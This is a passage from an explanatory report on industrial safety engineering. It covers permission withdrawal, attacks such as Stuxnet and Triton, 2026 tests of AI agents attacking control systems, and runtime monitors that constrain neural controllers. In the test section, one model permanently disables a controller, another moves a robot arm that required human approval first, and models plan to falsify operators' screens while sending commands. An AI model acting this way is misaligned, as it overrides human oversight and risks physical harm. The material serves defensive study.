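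Freezing the controller would leave the petrol flowing. Closing both valves immediately would be no better as a routine way to stop, because it could send a pressure surge back up the pipeline. In the middle phase, the best way to stop is to complete the step the controller has just lost permission to take. The high-high trip must stay active throughout, since it protects the tank whether or not anyone has permission to fill it.

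Somebody or something needs the authority to carry out the exit. If revoking permission blocks every command from the controller, the controller cannot close the valve on tank 1. If it keeps all its powers until the exit is complete, revoking permission achieves little, especially if the company did so because the controller was misbehaving. One answer is to give the exit steps to a separate fallback controller that can do nothing else.

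The depot also has to decide how to respond to a lost connection. If the controller needs a fresh permission every minute and the network fails, the depot can treat the silence as a withdrawal of permission. This prevents the controller from carrying on unsupervised, but each network fault then causes an unnecessary exit, just as a faulty sensor causes a spurious trip. A longer permission reduces needless exits but lets a bad controller continue for longer.

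Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, and testing the system by withdrawing authorisation at random points. Random tests are good at exposing phases the designers forgot, but they can miss short ones. If the delivery takes ten hours and both valves are open for two minutes, only one random withdrawal in 300 falls in those two minutes, and 100 such tests have a 72 per cent chance of missing them. The depot should therefore also withdraw authorisation deliberately in each phase, and while each valve is still moving.

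## Do the safeguards hold against a deliberate attack?

A random fault is unlikely to happen in the two minutes of a delivery when both valves are open, but someone who wants to damage the depot can wait for them. If technicians take the high-high trip out of service for nine hours of maintenance a year, the tank is without it for about 0.1 per cent of the time. That adds little to the risk of an accidental overfill, but an intruder who can read the maintenance schedule can attack during those nine hours.

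The earlier calculation for the tank assumed that the alarm and the trip fail independently. But if engineers can change the controller, the alarm and the trip from one computer, anyone who takes over that computer can disable all three, and the share of failures that the trip's channels have in common rises from 5 per cent to 100. If an intruder disables all three to cause an overfill once in 1,000 years, the tank overflows 100 times as often as the target allows, however reliable the devices are.

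Nobody can measure the rate of deliberate attacks the way engineers measure a sensor's failure rate. Sensors fail at much the same rate from year to year, but the number of attackers can change within weeks, and attackers look for whatever a company has left unprotected. Extra layers still help if each one forces an attacker to do something different, preferably in a different place, which three identical sensors on one network don't do.

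An attacker may also want to trigger the trip. Fail-safe equipment stops when it loses power or signal, so it is easy to stop on purpose. At the depot, the result is a missed delivery. In a power grid, a wave of needless disconnections could be the whole aim of the attack.

### False readings at Natanz

Security researchers discovered the malicious program Stuxnet in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed this. The program made some centrifuges run at harmful speeds while operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. According to Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist who analysed the code, an earlier version also interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure.

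Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time, though nobody has shown publicly how many of them Stuxnet broke. The centrifuges often failed anyway, which made the extra failures harder to recognise as sabotage.

The indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the operators by accident, and a supervisor could still work out the truth from other instruments. At Natanz, all the readings that passed through the infected controllers could be false and still agree with one another. A second screen doesn't help if its data come from the same controller, so operators need at least one important measurement that reaches them by another route, such as a vibration sensor with its own wiring and its own trip. On the petrol tank, this could be a float that moves a pointer on the outside wall.

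### The key at the petrochemical plant

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia attacked the protection system, using a program that researchers named Triton. The plant had separate protection controllers, as the standards require, but the intruders reached a computer that engineers used to program them. The controllers also had a physical key switch that would have blocked changes to the program in its normal running position, but somebody had left it in the position that allows reprogramming.

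The attack failed because of an error. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated, the redundant processors in the protection system detected a mismatch between their programs, and the system brought the plant to a safe state. An earlier shutdown, about two months before, had the same cause, but those who examined the equipment took it for an ordinary fault. Salem's owners had also failed to learn from their first shutdown.

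Counting this as a success for the safeguard would be too generous, because without the mismatch the controllers could have kept running with an altered program, and nobody would have known until a real demand arrived. Investigators have not established what the intruders planned to do next.

A safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves protects the plant from a faulty controller, but not from a person who can reach both systems over a network. The key could have stopped such an attacker, because nobody can turn it remotely, but like the padlock at Buncefield, it depended on people knowing why it mattered. Companies can keep the key in a supervisor's safe and connect the switch to an alarm that sounds whenever the switch leaves the running position.

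### What AI agents did in the 2026 tests

Stuxnet and Triton both required specialists who understood the target's equipment. Several tests have since examined how much of such specialists' work an AI system can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models up to February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part that imitates office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

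AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. Still, the best result rose from three steps to all seven in about three months, which is rapid progress.

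Researchers at the security company Forescout tested Claude on a real industrial controller that wasn't running a plant. They already knew how to make one model of controller run their own code, and they asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar model. Claude succeeded after about eight and a half hours, at a cost of $536, with a lot of human help. When the researchers asked it to go further, it permanently disabled the controller.

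Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But the test used Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps, compared with 22 for the early Mythos Preview.

The destroyed controller is an example of an irreversible action that nobody intended. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack. CISA and its partners also list bypassing safety processes among the risks of AI in operational technology. If the controller had been running our tank's inlet valve, the separate trip could still have closed the shutdown valve.

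Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ran the test that came closest to a real factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The AI models were given the network's boundaries but no engineering documents, and they achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Someone at our depot might need 20 minutes to reach and close a hand-operated valve.

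In the final test, a model took control of the robot arm and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first. In another test, a model took over the operators' screens and found that one gateway computer had open connections to 14 devices in both production areas, including every programmable controller it had identified. A single intrusion therefore reached both areas, which an analyst might have treated as independent. The model also recognised that it could send commands to the controllers while falsifying the screens, the combination Stuxnet used.

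Local safeguards blocked some commands. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a setting on the equipment prevented a remote motor start. Pogorelec mentions a protective relay among the devices, and a model worked out a possible way to take control of it, but the equipment listed does not include a separate protection system like the one on our tank. The test shows that AI models can reach industrial equipment and move it. It does not show whether a hardwired trip would have stopped a dangerous movement, or whether the models understand a chemical process well enough to choose the most harmful command.

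Simpler attacks have also caused physical harm. In 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states according to Pogorelec, or 12 according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators temporarily couldn't monitor their systems, and some had to briefly suspend the water supply or deal with sewage floods. Forescout points out that attackers don't need sophisticated methods when a utility leaves its controllers exposed to the internet.

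Defenders can use the same AI abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a test in the summer of 2025 in which a US national laboratory used Claude to recreate attacks on a model water-treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. At that speed, a company could repeat the attacks after every change to its defences.

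### Safeguards without software

Some safeguards have no program to alter and no network connection. A relief valve, for example, is a disc that a spring holds shut against the pressure in a vessel. For a 20-square-centimetre disc to open at 10 bar, the spring has to press with 2,000 newtons, about the weight of 200 kilograms. Above 10 bar the disc lifts and lets fluid escape, regardless of what the controller commands or the screens show.

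| Safeguard | What it does | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Releases pressure when the force on the disc exceeds the spring's | Corrosion, a blocked outlet, or more flow than it can pass |
| Hardwired trip | A simple level switch cuts the current to the shutdown valve | A stuck switch, or a wire that someone has connected across it |
| Mechanical stop | A piece of metal limits how far a valve or robot arm can move | Harm that is possible within the permitted range |
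| Physical key | Blocks reprogramming or starting until someone turns it | A key left in the wrong position |
| Hand-operated valve | Lets a person stop the flow without the controller | Too few people, or too little time |

A trip counts as hardwired only if the whole path is free of software. Many modern level sensors contain small computers, so a trip that connects such a sensor to a relay is still programmable.

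Companies had good reasons to replace simple devices with programmable ones. An electronic sensor can test itself and report a fault, which a relief valve cannot do, and a program can handle conditions too complicated for a spring. The sensible arrangement is to keep the programmable protection for most demands and back it up with a simple device for the few events the plant could not recover from.

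Engineers commonly size a relief valve for the largest flow that any one failure would cause, because two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen together. Suppose a loss of cooling in a vessel would produce 10 kilograms of vapour a second, and a feed valve stuck open would add 6. A relief valve that can pass 12 kilograms a second is large enough for either failure, but an attacker who causes both produces 16, and the pressure keeps rising even though the relief valve opens as designed. Before relying on the valve to protect against attacks, engineers should therefore recalculate its size for failures that someone could cause together.

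### Starting from the worst consequence

The Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start with the few events that would be intolerable and assume that a capable attacker will eventually get into the network. They trace what the attacker would need to know, reach and change to cause each event, then look for a change to the equipment that would make the event impossible or at least much less severe. Where they can't find one, they improve detection.

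At the depot, the worst event is a large overflow of petrol. To cause one, an attacker would have to keep the inlet valve open, hide the rising level and stop the shutdown valve from closing. The depot could add a float switch that cuts the current to the shutdown valve without going through a computer. It could also fit a narrower section of pipe to limit the filling rate, so that less petrol escapes before someone intervenes. The company could recover from diesel in the petrol tank, so it can rely on passwords, firewalls and a density meter to guard against that.

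Working in this order means engineers don't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, which nobody knows. But without a frequency, they can't calculate how much protection is enough, and they could spend money guarding against an event that no attacker would ever attempt. Keeping the list short limits that waste. Like other safeguards, the method covers only what somebody thought of, and it still leaves attackers able to do plenty of damage. Pogorelec reports that one attack put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days, which is costly but recoverable.

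### Running the plant by hand

When a company can no longer trust its computers, its last resort is to run the plant without them. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. The distributors' control centres took months to recover.

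That worked because the equipment had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. Manual operation is harder at wind and solar farms, which are scattered and usually unstaffed. Attackers struck such sites in Poland in December 2025. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, blames the group behind the Ukrainian attack. Lee also asks companies whether they could still operate manually if an AI supplier failed and its product suddenly became unavailable. Operators who leave the work to an automated controller for years may lose the skill to do it themselves, so they need regular practice.

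Manual operation may have to last a long time. In a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, the SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one in five incidents took over a month to remedy fully. According to Lee, industrial organisations took an average of 42 days to detect and contain ransomware, but those with comprehensive monitoring took five days. Lee's company sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better run in other ways. A plant can return to normal operation before the clean-up ends, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical period of manual work.

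The number of staff a plant needs depends on how long the disruption lasts. Two people working 12-hour shifts can keep one post staffed around the clock for two days, but a month takes four people working 42-hour weeks. A depot with three such posts therefore needs six trained people for a weekend and 12 for a month, before allowing for illness or leave. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. For the depot, that would mean paying for people and handwheels it may not need for years.

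## How can a simple monitor limit a controller that cannot be verified?

Handwheels are a fallback for when a company cannot trust its computers. Letting a neural network run a process creates a milder version of that problem every day. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It may run the process better than a conventional controller, but usually nobody can prove that it will respond safely in every situation.

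The trip on the petrol tank needs no such proof, but it monitors only one level and stops the delivery when it acts. Other machines have limits that depend on several quantities, and some, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep running after a safeguard acts. For these cases, control engineers have developed monitors that predict the state a command would lead to and intervene only if the plant could not safely recover from it.

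### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the plant most of the time. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the plant within its limits, provided it takes over in time. The switching logic, or monitor, ensures that this handover happens in time.

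The baseline controller doesn't need to be able to perform the advanced controller's task. In one of Maderbacher and colleagues' simulations, the advanced controller drives a racing car around a track, while the baseline controller can only steer to the middle of the road and stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, with the learned controller providing the skill and the monitor determining how long that controller stays in charge.

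Simplex began as a way to upgrade factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process. The plant never adopted it because the technician who programmed the controllers had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

Three computers with majority voting would not have helped. If the company upgrades one computer, the other two outvote it, however good the new program is. If it upgrades two and the new program has a bug, their faulty outputs can outvote the third. Sha and colleagues therefore let one program control the plant while the others check how the plant behaves instead of whether the programs' outputs agree. They demonstrated the idea on a pendulum that a motor balances upright, and invited audiences to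 put bugs into its controller while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes an early example, the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complicated. A second controller used rules developed for the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older rules could handle. "Simple" here means well understood,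 so even a long program can count as simple after enough years of use.

The controller that nobody can verify may also be a person. Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. It acts as late as it safely can, to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Sha gives the example of a morphine pump that has to be safe even if a hospital patient keeps pressing the button for more.

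Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must keep working through every fault the designers have assumed. The Therac-25 did not meet the first condition, because its checks were part of the program they were supposed to guard.

### The recoverable set

The monitor must switch control to the baseline controller before the plant leaves the recoverable set, which contains every state from which that controller can still keep the plant within its limits. A plant can leave this set well before anything visibly goes wrong.

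Suppose a tank fills much faster than the petrol tank. Its level rises by up to 0.5 metres a minute, it overflows at 10 metres, and its inlet valve takes two minutes to close. A neural network operates the valve, and the baseline controller can only close it. If the valve is open and the level is above 9 metres, the tank may overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately, because the level can rise by up to a metre before it shuts. The recoverable set therefore extends to 9 metres when the valve is open and 10 metres when it is shut, so a state has to include the valve's position as well as the level.

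The monitor must act before the level reaches 9 metres, because it checks only once a minute and the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 metres:

10 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) − 0.1 = 8.4 metres

Suppose the gauge reads just under 8.4 metres when the true level is 8.5, so the monitor leaves the network in control. A minute later the level is 9 metres and the monitor signals the valve to close. Two minutes after that, the valve is shut and the tank is exactly full, so a real design would add some margin.

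The calculation assumes full flow until the valve has closed. If the flow dropped steadily instead, the level would rise only half a metre while the valve closed, and the monitor could wait until the level reached 8.9 metres. But many valves cut off most of the flow only near the end of their travel, so the company would have to measure how the flow falls as the valve closes before relying on that figure.

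| Change to the tank | Level at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 m |
| Valve takes 5 minutes to close | 6.9 m |
| Monitor checks every 5 minutes | 6.4 m |
| Monitor checks every 6 seconds | 8.85 m |
| Gauge can be wrong by 0.5 m | 8.0 m |
| Only one of two equal pumps can run | 9.15 m |

Every extra minute of delay reduces the range of levels in which the network can operate by half a metre, or 5 per cent of the tank's capacity. A faster valve or more frequent checks widen that range without any change to the network.

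The last row shows the benefit of using current conditions instead of the worst possible ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery robot, whose monitor uses the bend ahead instead of the sharpest bend the robot could meet. However, the information has to stay true for long enough. If someone can start the second pump while the valve is closing, 9.15 metres is too high.

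For one tank, this is essentially the calculation that the British guidance uses to space alarm levels, and the monitor is little more than a trip set at the right level. The recoverable set is more useful when safety depends on several quantities at once. Maderbacher and colleagues simulated two small tanks connected by a pipe, with an inlet on the left and a drain on the right. Neither level was allowed to exceed 0.8 metres. If the level in the right-hand tank fell below 0.12 metres, it had to return to 0.3 metres within 30 units of time. Whether the inlet should be open depends on both levels and the time left.

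In one test, the advanced controller never added any water. The monitor left it in control until the last moment when the baseline controller could still meet the deadline, then switched to the baseline controller, which filled the tank. So a monitor can make up for a missing command as well as refuse a bad one.

Another advanced controller added water constantly and alternated rapidly with the baseline controller while the tanks were nearly full. Such switching can wear out equipment, so designers often require the plant to be well inside the recoverable set before the advanced controller regains control. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, did this for a pendulum balanced by a neural network. Their monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region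 they considered recoverable. The monitor took control away from the network when the number reached 1 and returned it when the number fell to 0.1.

For most machines, nobody can calculate the recoverable set exactly, so engineers calculate a smaller set that they can prove is safe. The monitor therefore intervenes more often than necessary. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to analyse one baseline controller. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small set and enlarge it during operation. When the advanced controller is about to leave the set, the monitor tries to prove that the baseline controller could also recover from the new state. If it cannot finish the proof in time, the baseline controller takes over.

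### Correcting a command instead of switching

Other monitors, such as shields, leave the advanced controller in charge and change only its unsafe commands. To build a shield, engineers write a rule in formal logic, and a program uses a model of the plant to work out in advance which actions in each state could make the rule impossible to keep. While the plant runs, the shield replaces those actions or removes them from the controller's options. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes the use of shields in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

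The rule can cover a sequence of events. For a pipeline delivering fuel into two tanks, the rule might be that neither tank may overflow and at least one inlet valve must stay open while fuel is moving. The shield then has to look ahead. If the valve on tank 2 takes two minutes to open, the shield must make the controller open it while tank 1 still has room, because waiting until tank 1 is full would be too late. This works best when the plant has a manageable number of states, because the program has to consider all of them.

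Control barrier functions suit quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or flow. Engineers choose a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition for a controller that acts in steps:

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(x_now)

Here x_now is the current state and x_next is the state after the next step. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining margin the plant may use up in one step. If *h* starts positive and the condition holds at every step, *h* never becomes negative, so the plant stays in the safe set. Before each step, a filter leaves the controller's proposed command unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise looks for the closest command that does.

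Suppose our tank had a valve that could change the flow instantly. Let *h* be 10 metres minus the level, and let η be 0.2. At 7 metres, *h* is 3, so the level may rise by up to 0.6 metres in the next minute and the filter allows full flow. At 9 metres, *h* is 1 and the level may rise by only 0.2 metres. If the network commands a rise of 0.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2. The tank fills more slowly as it approaches the limit, and the level takes just over seven minutes to rise from 7.5 to 9.5 metres instead of four.

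With the real two-minute valve, this *h* would be wrong because a command to close has little effect on the level during the next minute. The designers would have to subtract the liquid that enters while the valve closes, so they would again be working with the recoverable set.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filtered systems can settle in unwanted places or repeat the same movement forever. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the controller may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps cancelling the movement, so the robot stays in front of the pillar indefinitely.

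### What recent experiments found

Kushwaha and Biron compared neural networks trained with a barrier filter to networks trained without one. All the tasks were simulated, and each result is an average over five trained networks.

| Task | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole along a path | 58% of runs | 0% | 141 | 136 |
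| Drone following a path in two dimensions | 39% of runs | 0% | 220 | 214 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 88% of steps | 2.4% | 4,347 | 2,540 |
| "Half-cheetah" runner with a speed limit | 98% of steps | 0.0% | 10,194 | 2,710 |

The filter lowered the scores of the cart and the drone by about 3 per cent. The walker's score fell by 42 per cent and the runner's by 73 per cent, but most of this loss came from the speed limit, since these tasks reward going fast. Networks without a filter that were penalised for speeding during training scored 2,697 and 2,751, with no violations to the first decimal place, so the filter did no better than an ordinary penalty on these two tasks. On the cart, between 1 and 6 per cent of runs were unsafe with penalties, and none were unsafe with the filter.

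The filter protected only the limits that Kushwaha and Biron had built into it. For a drone following a three-dimensional path, the built-in limit was a minimum altitude. The filtered drone never went below that altitude, but it broke some other limit, such as a maximum speed or angle, in 12.6 per cent of steps, compared with 12.2 per cent without the filter.

In another test, this drone was made 5 per cent heavier without changing the filter, and it broke the altitude limit in every run. Giving the filter a far more accurate model of the drone did not help, because a filter can only choose among commands that the equipment can carry out. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that.

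Kushwaha and Biron then tested 80 filtered networks to see whether each would, with 95 per cent confidence, break a protected limit in no more than 5 per cent of runs. Sixty-eight passed. This is useful evidence for a research method, but a depot with one delivery a day and a 5 per cent chance of an overfill at each delivery would have an overfill about every three weeks.

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex monitor on a real wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults into the advanced controller while the robot drove in circles, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The totals below sum their results across three arrangements of baseline controllers and three sizes of circle.

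| Prediction | Times the baseline controller took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

There were no violations in 70 takeovers, which is encouraging, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 4 per cent. The monitor used at most about 4 of the 50 milliseconds of computing time available in each control step.

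With the prediction set to 0.6 seconds, they then let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the baseline controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. They did not report any runs without the monitor, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the monitor and how much to the network's own driving.

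Nesti and colleagues tested their monitor, which used a laser scanner, on a rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitor fails.

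The network and the monitor ran on the same chip, but a separate layer of software isolated them from each other, and the network had no direct access to the motors. This is one way to meet Sha's condition that the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple one.

### What the monitor depends on

A monitor's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the plant. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety proof, Jäger and colleagues' robot stayed within its limit in all 4,000 runs while predicting just 0.05 seconds ahead. The real robot, predicting equally far ahead, strayed more than 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. In a more detailed simulator, 0.5 seconds appeared to be enough, but only 0.75 seconds prevented every violation on the real robot.

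Models learned from data can be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. Kushwaha and Biron first fitted theirs to recordings of an already trained controller, and gave the filter a margin that covered 95 per cent of the prediction errors. With newly trained networks, the same margin sometimes covered as little as 3 per cent. For one drone, the model predicted the opposite of the true effect of one of the four motors. The recorded controller had nearly always responded to the same situation in the same way, so the data could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the situation. Deliberately varying the commands while recording raised the typical coverage for the drones to between 88 and 96 per cent. Many plants' archives are likely to have the same weakness, because operators rarely vary their commands at random and instead respond to conditions, for example by closing a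 valve when the level is high.

A model can also become wrong later. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so that the original design no longer works. If corrosion slows our tank's valve from two minutes to four, a monitor that acts at 8.4 metres can let the level reach the equivalent of 11 metres. Technicians should therefore time the valve at every proof test.

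The monitor also needs trustworthy sensors, since a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield would hide an overfill from it. Nesti and colleagues note that their rover stops needlessly if the laser scanner shows an obstacle closer than it is, but may hit the obstacle if the scanner shows it farther away. Their monitor ignores the camera, because judging distance from pictures is less reliable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings.

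*FAITH* (2026) uses machine learning to produce the safety filter itself when a system has too many variables for simpler methods. This could allow more machines to have filters, but the filter is then another learned program that someone has to check.

Finally, the designers have to express the hazard as a condition on quantities the monitor can measure. Experience in aviation suggests that the most serious mistakes happen at this step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that its systems met their safety requirements. They trace the accidents caused by such systems, including those of the 737 MAX, to the requirements themselves. A monitor with a mathematical proof has the same weakness, because the proof covers only the condition its designers wrote down. Jäger and colleagues'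 robot could stay within a metre of its path and still run into a pedestrian standing there.

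## What is AI allowed to control in plants today?

A few companies already let AI adjust valves and pumps directly, and no general rule forbids it, but most industrial AI has less control. Companies use industrial AI in three ways, which differ in who or what stands between the AI's output and the valve.

| Arrangement | At the fuel depot | What can stop a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI suggests when to close the inlet valve, and an operator closes it | The operator, then the trip |
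| Supervised action | The AI prepares the "close" command, which goes out once an operator approves it | The operator's approval, then the trip |
| Direct control | The AI sends the command itself, and an operator can take over | Limits in the control system, then the trip |

Advice can come close to direct control if operators accept every suggestion. The trip works the same way in all three arrangements, as long as the AI cannot change it.

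### Google's data centres

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to carry heat away from their computers. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on sensor records to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system recommended settings to operators, and Google reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. But operators spent a lot of time carrying out the recommendations, so in 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself.

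Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and looked for the combination of settings that would use the least energy within a list of limits. It discarded options whose effects it could not predict confidently. A program in the cloud checked the chosen settings against limits the operators had written, and the control system on site then checked them against its own. If the connection failed or the AI broke a limit, conventional control took over. Operators could also end AI control at any time. They deliberately gave the AI a narrower range than the equipment could handle, which reduced the savings. Google reported savings of about 12 per cent at first and around 30 per cent after several months.

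The on-site check is the more valuable of the two because it still works if the cloud program is faulty or something corrupts the command on the way. But as at BC Hydro, one faulty sensor can make both checks wrong if they share it. Mistakes in cooling are also easier to recover from, because a bad setting usually takes minutes to cause a problem and a computer that gets too hot can slow down or switch off. Google's success is therefore weak evidence that AI can safely control chemical reactors, where a few minutes may be too long to leave a bad setting uncorrected.

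DeepMind later tested a similar controller in two commercial facilities with Trane, which makes cooling equipment. They reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in 2022. Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial cooling.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI program control a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant owned by JSR. Distillation columns separate mixtures of liquids by their boiling points. The program had learned by trial and error on a simulator. It had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible, even though the heat supply varied. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

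In 2023 Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, had formally adopted the program for permanent use after about a year of operation. Yokogawa reported that the program used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and that the same program still worked after a maintenance shutdown. In 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI programs control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. It reported that they cut the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, by 10 to 15 per cent.

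These figures come from the seller and measure efficiency, not safety. Even if nothing went wrong in the 35 days, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of upsets would still be one every 12 days. A clean year would lower that limit to one every four months. The petrol tank could tolerate only one upset every seven and a half years, so neither record would be long enough to justify weakening the protection system at a plant like that. In the published accounts, the AI does the work of the basic control system or of an operator, with no suggestion that it replaced a trip.

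### Power stations and grids

In electricity supply, AI mostly gives advice. The American power company Vistra built a neural network that every half hour suggests more efficient settings to its power station operators. Britain's grid operator uses solar output forecasts that a machine-learning program makes from satellite pictures of clouds. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, staff use a language model to search technical documents. A wrong answer can mislead an engineer, but the model has no connection to the reactor.

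AI also directly controls some equipment where firm local limits are in place. Siemens has used learned controllers to adjust how gas turbines burn fuel, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. Software such as Tesla's Autobidder uses machine-learning forecasts to decide when large batteries buy and sell electricity, and sends them the commands. A bad forecast can lose money, but separate electronics disconnect the battery if its cells get too hot or their voltage leaves the permitted range.

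Running a whole transmission grid is harder, and the best-known results come from simulators. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has held public competitions in which programs operate a simulated grid by switching lines, rearranging connections in substations and changing the output of generators. The best programs kept the grid running in many scenarios where doing nothing led to a blackout. But in a 2020 round with simulated attacks on power lines, even the winning programs failed to keep the grid running in some scenarios. A later round also rewarded programs for warning an operator before they ran into problems, which would be useful in a supervised system.

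A simulator lets researchers cause blackouts that nobody would risk on a real grid. But a program's score covers only the failures the simulator can reproduce. RTE's competitions were mainly about overloaded lines, so doing well in them is little evidence that a program can handle the rising voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### Language-model agents at an X-ray laboratory

The programs at Google and ENEOS Materials choose values for a fixed set of controls. An agent built on a language model can choose among many tools and combine them in ways its designers did not plan. Some of these agents already operate scientific equipment at the Advanced Photon Source, a laboratory near Chicago that produces intense X-rays for experiments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience there, including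 with two instruments that scan samples with very fine X-ray beams.

They treat the agent much as a plant treats a fallible operator. Their central rule is that nobody should rely on the agent to respect physical limits. The limits belong in the equipment's firmware (its built-in software) or in the software library that controls it. If neither has suitable limits, tool developers must write them into the agent's tools.

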